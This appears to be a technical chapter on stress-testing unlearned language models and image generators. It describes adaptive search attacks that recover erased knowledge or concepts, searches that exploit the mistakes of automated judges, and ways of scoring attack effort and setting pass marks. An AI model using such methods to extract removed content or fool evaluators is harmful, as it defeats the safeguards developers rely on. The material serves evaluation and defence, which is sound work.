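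## Adaptive search: using the model's responses to improve the next input

Testing a model with a fixed list of attack inputs can greatly underestimate what an attacker could extract, because an attacker can read each reply and revise the next input. When Rybak and colleagues put TOFU's plain questions to a small Llama model unlearned with RMU, it revealed 0.25% of the answers. Sampling 1,000 replies to each question without revising the prompt raised this only to 1.75%. When a second model revised the prompts in response to the replies, the rate reached 16.5%.

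Developers can also train a model to withstand attacks they already know. AdvUnlearn does this for image generators by training against adversarial prompts while erasing a concept. In *On the Vulnerability of Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, Beerens, Richardson and colleagues (2025) found that two earlier attacks restored Van Gogh's style in 2.8% of an AdvUnlearn model's images, while their own attack restored it in 33%.

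### The loop

Most adaptive searches follow the same five steps:

1. Propose one or more inputs, often starting from the plain question.
2. Query the model with each of them.
3. Score how close each response comes to the target.
4. Revise the best inputs and try again.
5. Stop when a response contains the target or the budget runs out.

Suppose a model answers "I don't know" when asked plainly for the novelist's birthplace, but answers "a port on the Atlantic coast" to one rewording. A fixed test would count both replies as failures, while an adaptive search would score the second higher and try variations on that rewording next. Au and colleagues' search for forgotten prompts works the same way, but it looks for the removed questions rather than their answers.

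Laboratories that test fingerprint readers also work in rounds. Part 3 of ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Biometric presentation attack detection* (2023) has a clause on iterative testing to find effective fakes. The standard recommends this practice, according to a summary of the same title by a seller, iTeh Standards. ISO/IEC warns that learning which material and presentation work best can raise the error rate for a species (fakes made by the same recipe), and that another tester may get a different rate. Recovery rates from a prompt search likewise depend on the search as well as the model. By analogy, a search method with fixed settings is a recipe, and all the inputs it produces are one species.

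### REBEL: searching with text alone

Rybak and colleagues' method, REBEL, uses one 7-billion-parameter Qwen model as both helper and judge. The helper writes prompts. The judge compares each of the unlearned model's replies with the true answer, scores it from 0 to 1 and decides whether the answer has leaked. If nothing has leaked, the best prompts go back to the helper with their scores. Its instructions are to abandon an approach that scored low, develop one that scored in the middle and change only the wording of one that scored high.

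The helper first writes 1,500 variants of the plain question. In the next four rounds it starts from 20, 12, 8 and 5 surviving prompts and writes 80, 50, 40 and 40 variants of each. The total is at most 4,220 prompts per question. The table gives the percentage of the 400 questions in TOFU's 10% split that leaked at least once. Gradient difference adds a term for the retain set to gradient ascent.

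| Unlearning method | Plain question | 1,000 replies, no revision | REBEL |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimNPO | 2.00 | 45.25 | 60.00 |
| NPO | 4.75 | 18.75 | 36.25 |
| AltPO | 1.50 | 13.25 | 30.00 |
| RMU | 0.25 | 1.75 | 16.50 |
| Gradient difference | 0.00 | 1.75 | 8.25 |

For SimNPO, most of the increase needs no search, because repeatedly asking for a new reply would reveal nearly half the answers. REBEL also had about four times as many attempts as the comparison. Going from 500 to 1,000 replies added 4 points for SimNPO and half a point for RMU. If two more doublings each added as much, the gap would shrink to about 7 points for SimNPO but hardly change for RMU.

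It is less clear how much of REBEL's success comes from feedback. The 1,500 prompts in the first round are all rewordings of one question, and Rybak and colleagues report that most successes come early. On a SimNPO model and 200 questions, a schedule with few rounds and many variants recovered 47.5%, and one with many rounds and few variants recovered 51%, each with a standard error of about 3.5 points. They also take growth in the cumulative number of high-scoring prompts as a sign that feedback works, but a cumulative number cannot fall, whether or not feedback helps. A better test would have the helper write all 4,220 prompts without seeing any scores.

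REBEL also has a version for multiple-choice questions, which needs access to the probability the model assigns to each option, not only its text output. On 100 biosecurity questions, it raised the accuracy of six unlearned models from 21–32% to 31–93%. NPO reached 60% and SimNPO 33%, although the two had similar scores on the usual measures of forgetting. Their order was reversed on TOFU.

The multiple-choice result is weak evidence of surviving knowledge. The helper has the correct answer and can rewrite the question until the model picks it, and some rewrites change the question's meaning. Running the same search towards a wrong option would show how much the search itself influences the result. If the model picked the wrong option as often, the search would be steering its choice without recovering any knowledge.

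### Three searches on image generators

Attacks on image generators usually start from a picture of the erased concept. The attacker adds noise to the picture and measures how well the edited generator predicts that noise from the noisy picture and a prompt. The prediction error tends to be smaller when the prompt fits the picture better.

**UnlearnDiffAtk** is the oldest of the three methods here. Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *To Generate or Not?*, start from the fact that a generator can double as a classifier. Given a picture and several captions, it can pick the caption that gives the smallest prediction error. They therefore look for the prompt *c* that minimises

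E ‖*ε* − *ε̂*(*x*, *c*)‖²,

where *x* is the noisy picture, *ε* the noise they added and *ε̂* the edited generator's prediction. In effect, they ask which caption the edited generator would itself choose for a Van Gogh. Earlier attacks needed the original generator or a separate classifier to steer the search, and this one needs neither. It does need the edited generator's weights, which it uses to work out how to change three to five tokens placed before an ordinary prompt. Forty steps took between 26 and 39 minutes per prompt on one graphics processor.

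Zhang and colleagues compared optimised prompts with random text, a control that many later papers lack. Against Gandikota and colleagues' method for erasing the concept of nudity, plain prompts succeeded 20.42% of the time, random text 57.75%, and optimised prompts 76.05%, with 40 tries each for random text and optimisation. Disturbing the prompt at random therefore accounted for about two-thirds of the gain here.

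**RECORD**, the method of Beerens and colleagues, needs the weights of both the edited and the original generator. It looks for a prompt *y* that makes the edited generator's predictions match those of the original when the original receives the target prompt:

E ‖*ε̂*(edited, *y*) − *ε̂*(original, target prompt)‖².

The search starts from 64 random tokens and changes one at a time. At each position it uses gradients to choose 64 candidates from the vocabulary, then accepts the best one only if it also lowers the error on a fixed set of noisy pictures. Twenty passes over the prompt require about 82,000 candidate evaluations.

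Beerens and colleagues' results include exceptions to their conclusion that the target can always be recalled. Against ScissorHands, another erasure method, RECORD produced garbage trucks in 1% of images, compared with 9.2% for the plain prompt. ScissorHands damages image quality more than the other methods do, which may explain this result.

**ReLAPSe** (Kolton, Marzol and colleagues, 2026) trains a language model to write the prompts. It rewards each prompt by how much it reduces the edited generator's error compared with an empty prompt, averaged over 12 noise levels. The language model writes eight prompts at a time, and training makes those with above-average rewards more likely. The method requires the generator's noise predictions but not its gradients.

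They trained one version separately for each target, for up to 1,000 steps, stopping at the first success. A second version used one prompt-writer for all targets, which took longer to train but then needed no further search. Against Gandikota and colleagues' method, plain prompts produced a church 14% of the time, the shared version 84% and the separate version 96%. For tench, the rates were 2%, 38% and 64%.

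The next table compares the three on Van Gogh's style, again after Gandikota and colleagues' erasure.

| Method | Access | Search budget per prompt | Success with plain prompts | Success after search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UnlearnDiffAtk | Edited generator's weights | 40 steps | 2% | 32% |
| RECORD | Weights of both generators | 20 passes over 64 tokens | 3.4% | 64% |
| ReLAPSe, separate version | Edited generator's noise predictions | Up to 1,000 training steps | 2% | 44% |

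These rates can't be used to rank the methods, because they are measured differently. RECORD's rate is a share of images, while ReLAPSe's is the share of targets for which any of several prompts worked, and Kolton and colleagues do not say how many prompts they sampled. When Beerens and colleagues ran UnlearnDiffAtk with 64 tokens and their own classifier, it scored 5.4% instead of 32%. UnlearnDiffAtk did worse than the plain prompt on three of six edited generators, which suggests that the set-up did not suit it.

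Kolton and colleagues copied their comparison figures from other papers, and the figures are inconsistent. For Van Gogh's style on the same edited generator, one of their tables lists 54% for P4D, an earlier attack, and another table lists 4%. A tester who wants to know which search is strongest has to rerun all the searches under the same conditions.

### Restoring a concept from almost anywhere

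Beerens and colleagues also optimised embeddings directly, without requiring them to match real tokens. They started some searches near a request for a painting in Van Gogh's style and others from random characters. In every region they sampled, they found a nearby embedding that restored the style.

In *Probing Unlearned Diffusion Models*, Han, Yang and colleagues (2024) suggest that because most erasure methods train on the concept's name, they mainly change how the generator responds to embeddings near that name. Embeddings farther away may still produce the concept. To find them, Han and colleagues searched using only the original generator. Each time they found an embedding that produced the concept, they trained a copy of the generator to treat it as a neutral prompt, then searched again. Repeating this pushed the search away from the name.

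The resulting embeddings restored Van Gogh's style an average of 45.3% of the time across four edited generators that the search had not used, while plain prompts never restored it. Embeddings from an ordinary search on one edited generator restored it 51% of the time on that generator and 60% on another, but only 1% and 9% on the remaining two.

If this explanation is right, testing a removal only with descriptions of the target mostly covers the region where the erasure was trained to work. Paraphrases of "a painting by Van Gogh" may all fall within that region. RECORD's prompts, which anyone could type, also stayed far from the target prompt, so the problem isn't limited to attackers who can set embeddings. Testers should therefore start some searches from unrelated text.

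The finding is weaker evidence that the generator still retains the style. The original generator behaved much the same in Beerens and colleagues' experiment, so the pattern may be a general property of embedding searches. Chen and colleagues showed that, in language models, optimised embeddings can also produce material a model never learned. Han and colleagues built their search on Textual Inversion, which teaches a generator a new "word" from a few pictures, so the search might also work for a painter absent from the generator's training data. As with inverted pictures, an invented style would be a useful control.

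Another limit is that an attack can bypass the edited part of the model. AdvUnlearn edits only the text encoder, and one attack sets the encoder's output directly. The attack's success rate of over 90% on Van Gogh's style was therefore to be expected and doesn't measure how well the edit works for typed prompts.

### Setting up a fair search

**The query budget** should count every query, including those for prompts the search discards. For attacks that use the weights, testers should also report computing time. A single final rate doesn't show how recovery changes with the budget, so it helps to record how many queries each target took and report recovery at several budgets. The invented figures below illustrate this, where *R* is again normalised recovery.

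| Queries allowed per question | Original | Retain-only | Unlearned | *R* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 92% | 5% | 8% | 0.03 |
| 100 | 97% | 12% | 40% | 0.33 |
| 5,000 | 100% | 70% | 82% | 0.40 |

When the search increases from 100 to 5,000 queries, the unlearned model's success rate doubles, but normalised recovery barely changes. Most of the extra successes come from searching so long that the search also gets the answer from a model that never learned it.

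Separate targets for tuning and testing matter because REBEL uses the true answer to guide its search. An attacker would have no reason to search for an answer they already had, and without it they could not tell which reply was right. For example, if thousands of replies about the novelist name Porto, Genoa or Lisbon, a tester who has the answer can stop at "Lisbon", but an attacker can't. Success on a question used for tuning therefore shows that some prompt draws out the answer, but not that an attacker would recognise it.

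To measure what an attacker could learn, the tester can tune the search on some of the forgotten people, freeze the best prompt patterns and apply them to the others with only a few attempts each. The tester should split the data by person, because questions about one person share facts. ReLAPSe's shared version could be tested this way, but Kolton and colleagues trained it on all their target pictures, so its rates don't show how well it would do on new ones.

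The same applies to the attack's settings. Zhang and colleagues used an attack length of five tokens for nudity, which was also the best of seven lengths tested on the same 142 prompts. The differences between lengths were small enough to be noise, but choosing the best one still slightly favours the attack.

**Transfer between models** tests whether inputs tuned on one model also work on another. Inputs that transfer are a threat even when the attacker has no access to the second model during the search. Failure to transfer is only weak evidence of removal, because a new search run directly on the second model might succeed.

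Transfer results can also suggest what a missing control would have shown. Zhang and colleagues tuned prompts on an edited version of Stable Diffusion 1.4, then tried them on Stable Diffusion 2.0, whose makers had filtered explicit images out of its training data. The prompts succeeded 42.5% of the time. The filter probably missed some images, so Stable Diffusion 2.0 is not a true retain-only model, but the result suggests that a prompt can succeed without the knowledge left in the edited model. Prompts tuned directly on Stable Diffusion 2.0 would probably have succeeded more often.

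Testers have to set the stopping rule before the search begins. Otherwise they can keep searching until a rival's model fails, or stop early when testing their own. The rule should set the maximum number of rounds and queries, define success, and apply equally to every model.

Testers should also specify how they will confirm a success. REBEL stops at the first reply that the judge counts as a leak, which may have occurred by chance. RECORD's evaluation is better because Beerens and colleagues generated ten images from each finished prompt and reported the share that showed the target. For a language model, the tester could generate ten new replies to the successful prompt and count the leak as confirmed only if at least five contain the answer.

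### Searching against the final judge

In REBEL, the judge that guides the search also decides whether it has succeeded. The search will then find the judge's mistakes as readily as the model's leaks. Suppose the judge wrongly credits a reply with probability *f*. If its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false success in *N* replies is

1 − (1 − *f*)^*N*.

If the judge makes one error in 10,000 replies, the chance of at least one error in 4,220 attempts is 34%. At one error in 1,000, it is over 98%. These figures are rough because errors on similar replies won't be independent, but a judge that looks almost perfect on a few hundred replies can still be too unreliable for a long search.

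Rybak and colleagues had a person check the judge's scores and found no false positives among the highest ones. They argue that the judge's errors mostly lower the success rates. That may be true for single replies, since the judge has strict instructions, but one of their examples shows how a missed leak can make the search look better than it is.

The example concerns Hina Ameen, an invented author who grew up in Karachi. Asked the plain question, the unlearned model correctly named Karachi, but the judge scored the reply 0.20 and did not count it as a leak. The search continued, and the helper put "Karachi" in its next prompts, although its instructions forbade including the answer. The model then described the landscape around the city, and the judge scored this reply 0.95. The model had already named the city in answer to the plain question, and the later prompts contained it. The judge's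 error therefore lowered the leak rate for plain questions and wrongly added a success for the search, though Rybak and colleagues present the case as the search overcoming that error.

A program can reject any prompt that contains the answer, although it may miss paraphrases and strong hints. A second judge that played no part in the search should score the final replies, and a person should read a sample of the successes. Running the whole search on a retain-only model with the same judges would catch much of the remaining error, because wrongly credited replies and prompts that hint at the answer would raise that model's success rate too.

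The image attacks are less exposed to this fault because they use prediction error to guide the search and a classifier to decide what the picture shows. The two are only partly separate in RECORD, where Beerens and colleagues use another version of Stable Diffusion as the classifier. It also chooses labels by comparing prediction errors, so a prompt that exploits a quirk of that measure might mislead both the search and the classifier. A different kind of classifier, or a few people looking at the pictures, would be a more independent check.

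## Scoring results by attack type, worst case and damage to ordinary use

A test that uses several types of attack gives a recovery rate for each. Biometric testers avoid averaging across attack types because an average can hide an attack that always works. They also measure how often a system rejects its genuine users. Measuring damage to ordinary use matters for unlearned models too, because a model that answered nothing would resist every attack.

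### The standard's error rates and their counterparts

ISO/IEC defines two rates for the component that detects fakes:

- **APCER** (attack presentation classification error rate) is the share of attacks from one species that the component mistakes for bona fide presentations.
- **BPCER** (bona fide presentation classification error rate) is the share of bona fide presentations that it mistakes for attacks.

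A fake finger that passes this check still has to match the owner's stored print, so there are separate rates for the whole system:

- **IAPAR** (impostor attack presentation accept rate) is the share of impostor attacks from one species that the system accepts.
- **RIAPAR** (relative impostor attack presentation accept rate) is IAPAR plus the false reject rate, the share of genuine attempts that the system rejects. A reader that keeps its IAPAR low by rejecting nearly everyone has a high RIAPAR.

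APCER and IAPAR also have versions for a given attack potential, which measures the knowledge, skill and resources an attacker needs. Each version gives the highest rate among species at or below that potential.

The counterparts below are drawn here and do not come from the standard.

| Biometric rate | Counterpart for an unlearned model |
|---|---|
| APCER | Share of one species' attack inputs that a prompt filter lets through, if there is a filter |
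| BPCER | Share of bona fide queries that the model or its filter wrongly refuses |
| IAPAR | Recovery rate |
| False reject rate | Share of bona fide queries that fail for any reason, including wrong answers and gibberish |
| RIAPAR | Recovery rate plus the share of bona fide queries that fail |
| APCER at a given attack potential | Highest rate at which any species within that limit passes the filter |
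| IAPAR at a given attack potential | Worst-species rate |

Recovery rate corresponds to IAPAR because most unlearned models have no separate detector, and only the final output counts. ISO/IEC also defines rates for presentations that produce no response. Testers of unlearned models should likewise count empty and unreadable replies separately.

### Why each species needs its own rate

ISO/IEC gives an example with ten species of fake, each presented 100 times. One system detects 90% of the attacks, catching every fake from nine species and none from the tenth. Another detects 85% of each species. The first system has the better average but is worse for security, because an attacker who learns about the tenth species can get in every time. It misses 100% of the fakes from its worst species, against 15% for the other system.

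The ranking reverses if attackers cannot use the tenth species. The system that catches 90% then stops every remaining attack, while the other still lets through 15% of each species. The developer of a hosted chatbot might block a known type of prompt, but cannot do so for people who have downloaded the weights.

The average also depends on which species the tester includes. Adding an eleventh species that the first system always missed would lower its average detection rate from 90% to 82%, below the other system's 85%, although neither system had changed.

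### Re-reading the eight suites

The results of Gupta and colleagues, who attacked four unlearned models with eight suites of prompts, look different when judged by the worst suite.

| | NPO | SimNPO | AltPO | RMU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average success rate | 72.8% | 74.7% | 75.3% | 84.3% |
| Worst suite | 87.5% | 85.0% | 90.0% | 95.0% |
| Successes in the worst suite, out of 40 | 35 | 34 | 36 | 38 |

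NPO is the most robust on average, but SimNPO is the most robust when each model is scored on its worst suite. Neither lead means much, because the gap on the worst suite is one question and the gap in the averages comes from six of 320 responses. If the true rates were 87.5% and 85%, a tester would need about 3,000 independent questions per model for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Asking both models the same questions and comparing their answers question by question could reduce that number.

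When a tester compares noisy success rates for several attack types, the highest tends to be an overestimate. If eight attack types each had a true success rate of 75% and were each tested with 40 independent questions, the highest observed rate would average about 84%. A tester can correct for this by finding the most successful attack type with one set of questions and measuring its rate again with another. The results should also include the number of attack types tested, because testing more of them tends to raise the maximum.

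The worst raw rate is relevant to the resistance claim. For the removal claim, the tester should look for the attack type with the highest normalised recovery, which may not be the type with the worst raw rate.

### What small samples and clean results can show

A 95% interval gives the range of true rates that fit a result reasonably well. The Wilson interval, a standard method for small samples, runs from 71% to 93% for SimNPO's 34 successes out of 40 and from 84% to 99% for RMU's 38, so even these two intervals overlap.

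When an attack never succeeds in *n* independent attempts, the 95% upper bound on its true success rate is

1 − 0.05^(1/*n*),

or roughly 3/*n*. No successes in 40 attempts leaves room for a true rate of about 7%, and none in 300 for about 1%. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, turns this into a planning rule. If the true rate is 1%, a tester needs 299 prompts to have less than a 5% chance of seeing no successes. If it is 0.1%, the tester needs 2,995, and a test with 520 prompts will come back clean 59% of the time.

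These calculations assume that the attempts are independent, which is rarely true of questions about the same person. Kaur uses a standard correction that divides the number of prompts by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of prompts in each group and *ρ* is the correlation between results within a group. Gupta and colleagues' 40 questions concern two authors, so *m* is 20. If *ρ* is a modest 0.1, the 40 questions carry about as much information as 14 independent ones. Covering more people would help more than asking more questions about the same two.

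Testers also have to say what counts as one attempt. Kaur points to Anthropic's report on its Claude 2 model, in which four of 328 prompts drew out a harmful response. Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in all, but counted prompts rather than responses, so readers can't work out what share of responses were harmful. Kaur counts an adaptive search, where each prompt builds on the last, as one attempt, even if it uses thousands of prompts aimed at one question. Repeating the attempt means running the search again from scratch.

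A failed attack is evidence of removal only if the attack would probably have worked on a model that still had the target. Running the attack on the original and retain-only models gives the success rates needed to judge this. If a search succeeds 90% of the time on the original model and 10% on the retain-only model, a failure is nine times as likely from a model without the target (a 90% failure rate against 10%). If the retain-only success rate is 85%, a failure is only 1.5 times as likely (15% against 10%).

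This calculation can overstate the evidence, because the original model was not trained to withhold the answer. Kaur raises a similar problem with models that behave differently when they detect a test. A better comparison would be a model known to have the target but trained to say "I don't know".

### Repeated attempts

Language models usually choose each word at random according to its probability, so asking the same question again can produce a different answer. Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Leak@k*, measure the expected score of the most revealing reply among *k* replies to one question. When each reply either leaks or doesn't, this is the chance of at least one leak. They sample *n* replies, count the *c* that leak, and estimate the chance as

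1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*),

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* replies from *n*. If two of 200 replies leak, the chance of a leak is 1% for one reply and 87% for 128.

They applied this to a Llama model with 1 billion weights on TOFU. They used a second model to check whether each reply implied the true answer. The last two columns add normalised recovery, *R*, calculated here from their figures.

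| Model | 1 reply | 128 replies | *R*, 1 reply | *R*, 128 replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 28.8% | 88.6% | 1 | 1 |
| Retain-only | 16.9% | 62.2% | 0 | 0 |
| Gradient difference | 26.1% | 83.5% | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| NPO | 20.6% | 74.5% | 0.31 | 0.47 |
| RULE | 0.1% | 4.1% | −1.41 | −2.20 |

Much of NPO's rise from 20.6% to 74.5% comes from having 128 chances to guess, since the retain-only model, which never saw the answers, rises to 62.2%. NPO still leaks more than the retain-only model, and the gap widens with more replies.

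Their own method, RULE, repeatedly samples replies from the model, adds those that leak to the forget set and trains again. They present its low leak rates as a success, and it also had the best score on retained questions. But a model that never learned about these authors would eventually guess many of the answers, and the RULE model almost never does. This satisfies someone who wants the answers never to appear, but the model does not behave like one retrained without the data, and its unusual avoidance of the answers might show an outsider what the developer removed.

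The average success rate for a single reply does not determine the success rate over many replies. The retain-only model's replies were correct 16.9% of the time on average, but in 128 tries per question it got only 62.2% of the questions right at least once, because its chance on some questions is close to zero. If every question had the same 16.9% chance, the model would almost certainly have got each one right at least once.

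Leakage also depends on sampling settings. One setting, top-*p*, limits each choice to the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least *p*. On TOFU, sampling extra replies added little leakage when *p* was 0.2, even when other settings favoured varied output, but much more when *p* was 1. A test at a low *p* is therefore a poor guide to leakage from a product that uses a high one.

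### When the judge is wrong

In Gupta and colleagues' audit, a person agreed with the judge on seven of ten responses. Even if the ten had been chosen at random, that result would be consistent with a true agreement rate anywhere from about 35% to 93%, and they were instead picked to cover different methods and scores. Four of the ten scores were close to 0.2, the threshold for a leak.

| Response about the invented author Nikolai Abilov | Human verdict | Judge's score |
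|---|---|---|
| Credits him with programming manuals | No leak | 0.189 |
| Correctly says that he identifies as LGBTQ+ | Clear leak | 0.190 |
| Wrongly gives his genre as computer programming | No leak | 0.213 |
| Partly describes how his identity influenced his work | Partial leak | 0.214 |

Small changes to the threshold greatly change the number of leaks. The judge counts nine of the ten responses as leaks at a threshold of 0.18, seven at 0.2 and five at 0.22. No threshold would match all the human verdicts, because the wrong answer about the jobs of Al-Kuwaiti's parents had the second-highest score of the ten.

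Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, give a formula for the effect of such errors. If *α* is the true success rate, the rate a judge reports will on average be

(true positive rate) × *α* + (false positive rate) × (1 − *α*).

The true positive rate is the share of real leaks the judge catches, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless replies it wrongly counts as leaks. A tester who knows both can solve for the true leak rate, *α*, but this audit is too small to estimate them reliably. The judge caught five of six real leaks and wrongly counted two of four harmless replies. Correcting for those rates changes NPO's score from 72.8% to 68% and RMU's from 84.3% to 103%, which is impossible.

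A judge can also make different errors on different models. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems have the same true success rate of 50%, and the judge is 80% accurate on both. But it reports 46% for one and 60% for the other, because it makes more false positives and fewer false negatives on the second. This could easily happen with unlearned models. AltPO trains a model to give plausible false answers, so a judge that credits plausible answers would make that model seem to leak more than one that produces gibberish. Testers should therefore have people check a random sample of replies from each model and each attack type, including replies the judge did not count as leaks.

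Changing the judge can reverse the ranking of two models. Chouldechova and colleagues cite an attack on two Claude models whose success rate was 24% on Haiku and 40% on Sonnet under a rule-based judge, but 64% on Haiku and 36% on Sonnet under a judge based on ChatGPT.

*What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) compared eight judges on the same 1,040 responses to harmful requests, half from Llama 2 and half from Llama 3. Depending on the judge, the attack success rate for a single model ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%. One judge rated Llama 2 more vulnerable and another rated Llama 3 more vulnerable, while a human annotator found little difference. The second judge had flagged refusals because they mentioned bombs or weapons. For a judge that scored responses from 1 to 5, the success rate was 4.6% when scores of 3 or more counted as successes and 1.3% when only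 a 5 did.

Judges of unlearning may agree more often than judges of harm, because whether a reply contains a novelist's birthplace is a more factual question than whether it is harmful. They still need a rule for partial answers, lucky guesses and replies that name several cities.

### Comparing rates from different studies

Chouldechova and colleagues argue that researchers often compare success rates that measure different things. They say a comparison is meaningful only if the quantities are comparable and the tests measure them accurately. In one study they criticise, a new attack on a Llama 2 model had a success rate of 89%, compared with 31% for an older one. The new attack had 392 tries per request, from eight replies under each of 49 sampling settings, while the older one had a single try. A prompt that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 independent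 tries.

In another test, asking a smaller Llama 2 model each plain question 50 times, with settings that made its replies highly varied, succeeded on 83% of requests. The best of 17 elaborate attacks in an earlier study had reached 88%, although that study used a somewhat different judge. Repeating the plain question is therefore a baseline that any attack on an unlearned model should have to beat.

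The same problem affects the figures for NPO on TOFU. Gupta and colleagues report an average success rate of 72.8%, while Rybak and colleagues' search reached 36.25%. The two studies used different models, forget sets, judges and numbers of attempts, so these figures don't show that one attack is twice as strong as the other.

ISO/IEC likewise warns that error rates may not be comparable even across similar tests.

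### Wrong refusals and lost knowledge

The bona fide queries should include questions close to the target, because general benchmarks can miss damage there. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) tests a method that trains a model to answer "No idea" to forgotten questions. The study put 400 retained questions on neighbouring topics to the model, each in ten wordings. The model refused 3.4% of the time and repeated fragments of a refusal another 0.8% of the time. The combined rate of 4.2% varied widely by topic. It was 0.5% for questions about space missions and 9.0% for questions related to the Cod Wars, a series of fishing disputes between Britain and Iceland. Testers should report the worst topic as well as the average, as they do for attacks.

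Besides refusing ordinary questions, an unlearned model may answer them confidently and be wrong. In *PreUnlearn*, Su, Shah and Le (2026) used gradient ascent to make a Llama model unlearn sets of Wikipedia passages, then gave it multiple-choice questions. Accuracy fell by 9.3 points on the removed passages, 3.6 points on other passages about the same topic and 2.9 points on unrelated topics, nearly a third of the intended loss. They ran this check on only one combination of model and method, and gradient ascent did far more damage than the two other methods in their main experiment.

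Legitimate queries can also resemble the forget set in form. *Exploring and Bridging Knowledge Holes in Unlearned Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) describes a benchmark that applies patterns from forget-set responses to harmless subjects. The benchmark measures refusals and reply quality separately from general ability. For the novelist born in Lisbon, a tester could ask for short biographies, in the same format as hers, of writers the model should still know about.

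Averages can hide damage to individual items too. In image classifiers, *Forgetting Has Neighbors* (2026) found that an unlearned model can match a retrained one on average but differ sharply on particular retained examples. Testers should therefore give the original, retain-only and unlearned models the same legitimate queries and compare the answers one by one. If the original model already got a question wrong, unlearning did not cause the failure. If the retain-only model also fails a question that the original answered correctly, the missing data may be the cause, and a better unlearning method might not help.

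Gupta and colleagues measured damage to ordinary use with TOFU's Model Utility, a harmonic mean of three scores across retained authors, real authors and facts about the world. The four methods scored between 0.484 and 0.500 on the split the researchers attacked. Their table has no score for the original model, so these figures don't show how much each method reduced utility.

### How one number hides a bad trade

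Biometric researchers have combined the two kinds of error in the average classification error rate (ACER). *Unseen Face Presentation Attack Detection Using Class-Specific Sparse One-Class Multiple Kernel Fusion Regression* (2019) defines it as the average of BPCER and the APCER of the worst species. ISO/IEC has deprecated the measure, but according to *Diff-IrisPAD* (2026), researchers still commonly report it to compare their results with earlier work.

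The invented figures below show what goes wrong when a tester does the same for unlearned models.

| Model | Worst-species rate | Bona fide queries that fail | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 4% | 36% | 20% |
| Balanced | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Leaky | 36% | 4% | 20% |
| Produces only gibberish | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Original, before unlearning | 98% | 2% | 50% |

The cautious model fails more than a third of ordinary questions, while the leaky one reveals the target in more than a third of attacks. Their average scores are equal, even though a hospital and a search engine operator would choose differently between them. The average is also the same for a ruined model and one that has unlearned nothing. RIAPAR is a sum of the same kind, so it would have the same weakness if a tester reported it alone.

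Busch advises against two similar combined rates and suggests fixing one error and reporting the other. For example, BPCER20 is the BPCER when the APCER is 5%, or 1 in 20. Makers of fingerprint readers can reach a chosen rate by moving the detector's threshold. Unlearned models have no such threshold, but a developer can save several versions of a model as unlearning proceeds. The tester can then find the earliest version with a worst-species rate of 5% or less and report how many bona fide queries it fails, using new questions for the final measurement. Forty attempts per species would not be enough, because the rate could still be 7% even if every attempt failed. Supporting a limit of 5% takes at least 59 independent attempts per species with no successes.

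## Rating the effort an attack needs and setting a pass mark

Suppose two attacks each make an unlearned model name Lisbon as the novelist's birthplace in 30% of attempts. One is a reworded question that anyone could type, while the other takes a machine-learning expert most of a week on powerful hardware. Far more people could carry out the first attack, so a limit on recovery rates also has to specify how much effort an attacker may use.

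### Points for five factors

One way to score effort comes from Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating the security of IT products. Under its handbook, the *Common Methodology for Information Technology Security Evaluation* (2022), evaluators give an attack points for each of five factors and add them up.

| Factor | Levels and points |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Up to 1 day 0, 1 week 1, 2 weeks 2, 1 month 4, 2 months 7, 3 months 10, 4 months 13, 5 months 15, 6 months 17, longer 19 |
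| Expertise | Layman 0, proficient 3, expert 6, multiple experts 8 |
| Knowledge of the system | Public 0, restricted 3, sensitive 7, critical 11 |
| Window of opportunity | Unnecessary or unlimited 0, easy 1, moderate 4, difficult 10, none (the attack cannot work) |
| Equipment | Standard 0, specialised 4, bespoke 7, multiple bespoke 9 |

Expertise is general skill, and knowledge is information about the particular product. The window of opportunity depends on how long the attacker needs access and how many copies of the product the attack uses up. Specialised equipment is anything an attacker can acquire without undue effort, such as hundreds of PCs linked over the internet. Bespoke equipment is specially made, restricted or very expensive.

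The total falls into one of five bands.

| Total | Attack potential required |
|---|---|
| 0–9 | Basic |
| 10–13 | Enhanced-Basic |
| 14–19 | Moderate |
| 20–24 | High |
| 25 or more | Beyond High |

The product's rating is one band below that of the easiest attack that works. If that attack scores 21, in the High band, the product resists attackers with Moderate potential.

In a Common Criteria example, a terminal allows 60 guesses an hour at a user's numeric code. Finding a four-digit code takes about 42 hours on average, and the attack scores 1. The commentary treats that score as too low to rate, but the table starts the Basic band at 0. The ratings below follow the table.

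Common Criteria also warns that the point values are "not mathematically proven" and may need adjusting for a particular technology. Evaluators can choose values between the listed ones. They must also consider weaknesses in combination, because one may make another easier to exploit. For a language model, this is a reason to test translation and role-play together as well as separately.

### A published fingerprint rating

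Henniger, Scheuermann and Kniess, in *On security evaluation of fingerprint recognition systems*, used these factors to rate the effort of making a fake finger from an existing fingerprint image. The work takes less than a week (1 point) and a proficient person (3). It needs only public knowledge (0), no special access (0) and some specialised equipment (4). The total is 8 points, which is rated Basic. With the readers' liveness detection switched off, they could make a working fake for every type of sensor they tested.

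A complete attack usually has more than one step. Henniger and colleagues gave 14 points to lifting a usable print from a surface and 22 to getting past liveness detection. They score an attack by its hardest step, and when an attacker can choose between routes, they use the score of the easiest route. Using a fake finger is therefore rated High against a reader with effective liveness detection and Moderate against one without it. Counting only the hardest step ignores the work in the others, so this rule can understate the effort but not overstate it.

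An outsider attacking an unlearned model may have to find out what the developer removed, draw out an answer, and then check whether it is right. A tester who has the forget set can skip the first and last steps, so a rating based only on the tester's work will understate the effort many real attackers need. Common Criteria requires evaluators to consider what it takes to turn a laboratory result into a useful attack. For example, if an experiment reveals part of a secret key, they have to consider how the attacker would get the rest.

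### Finding an attack and repeating it

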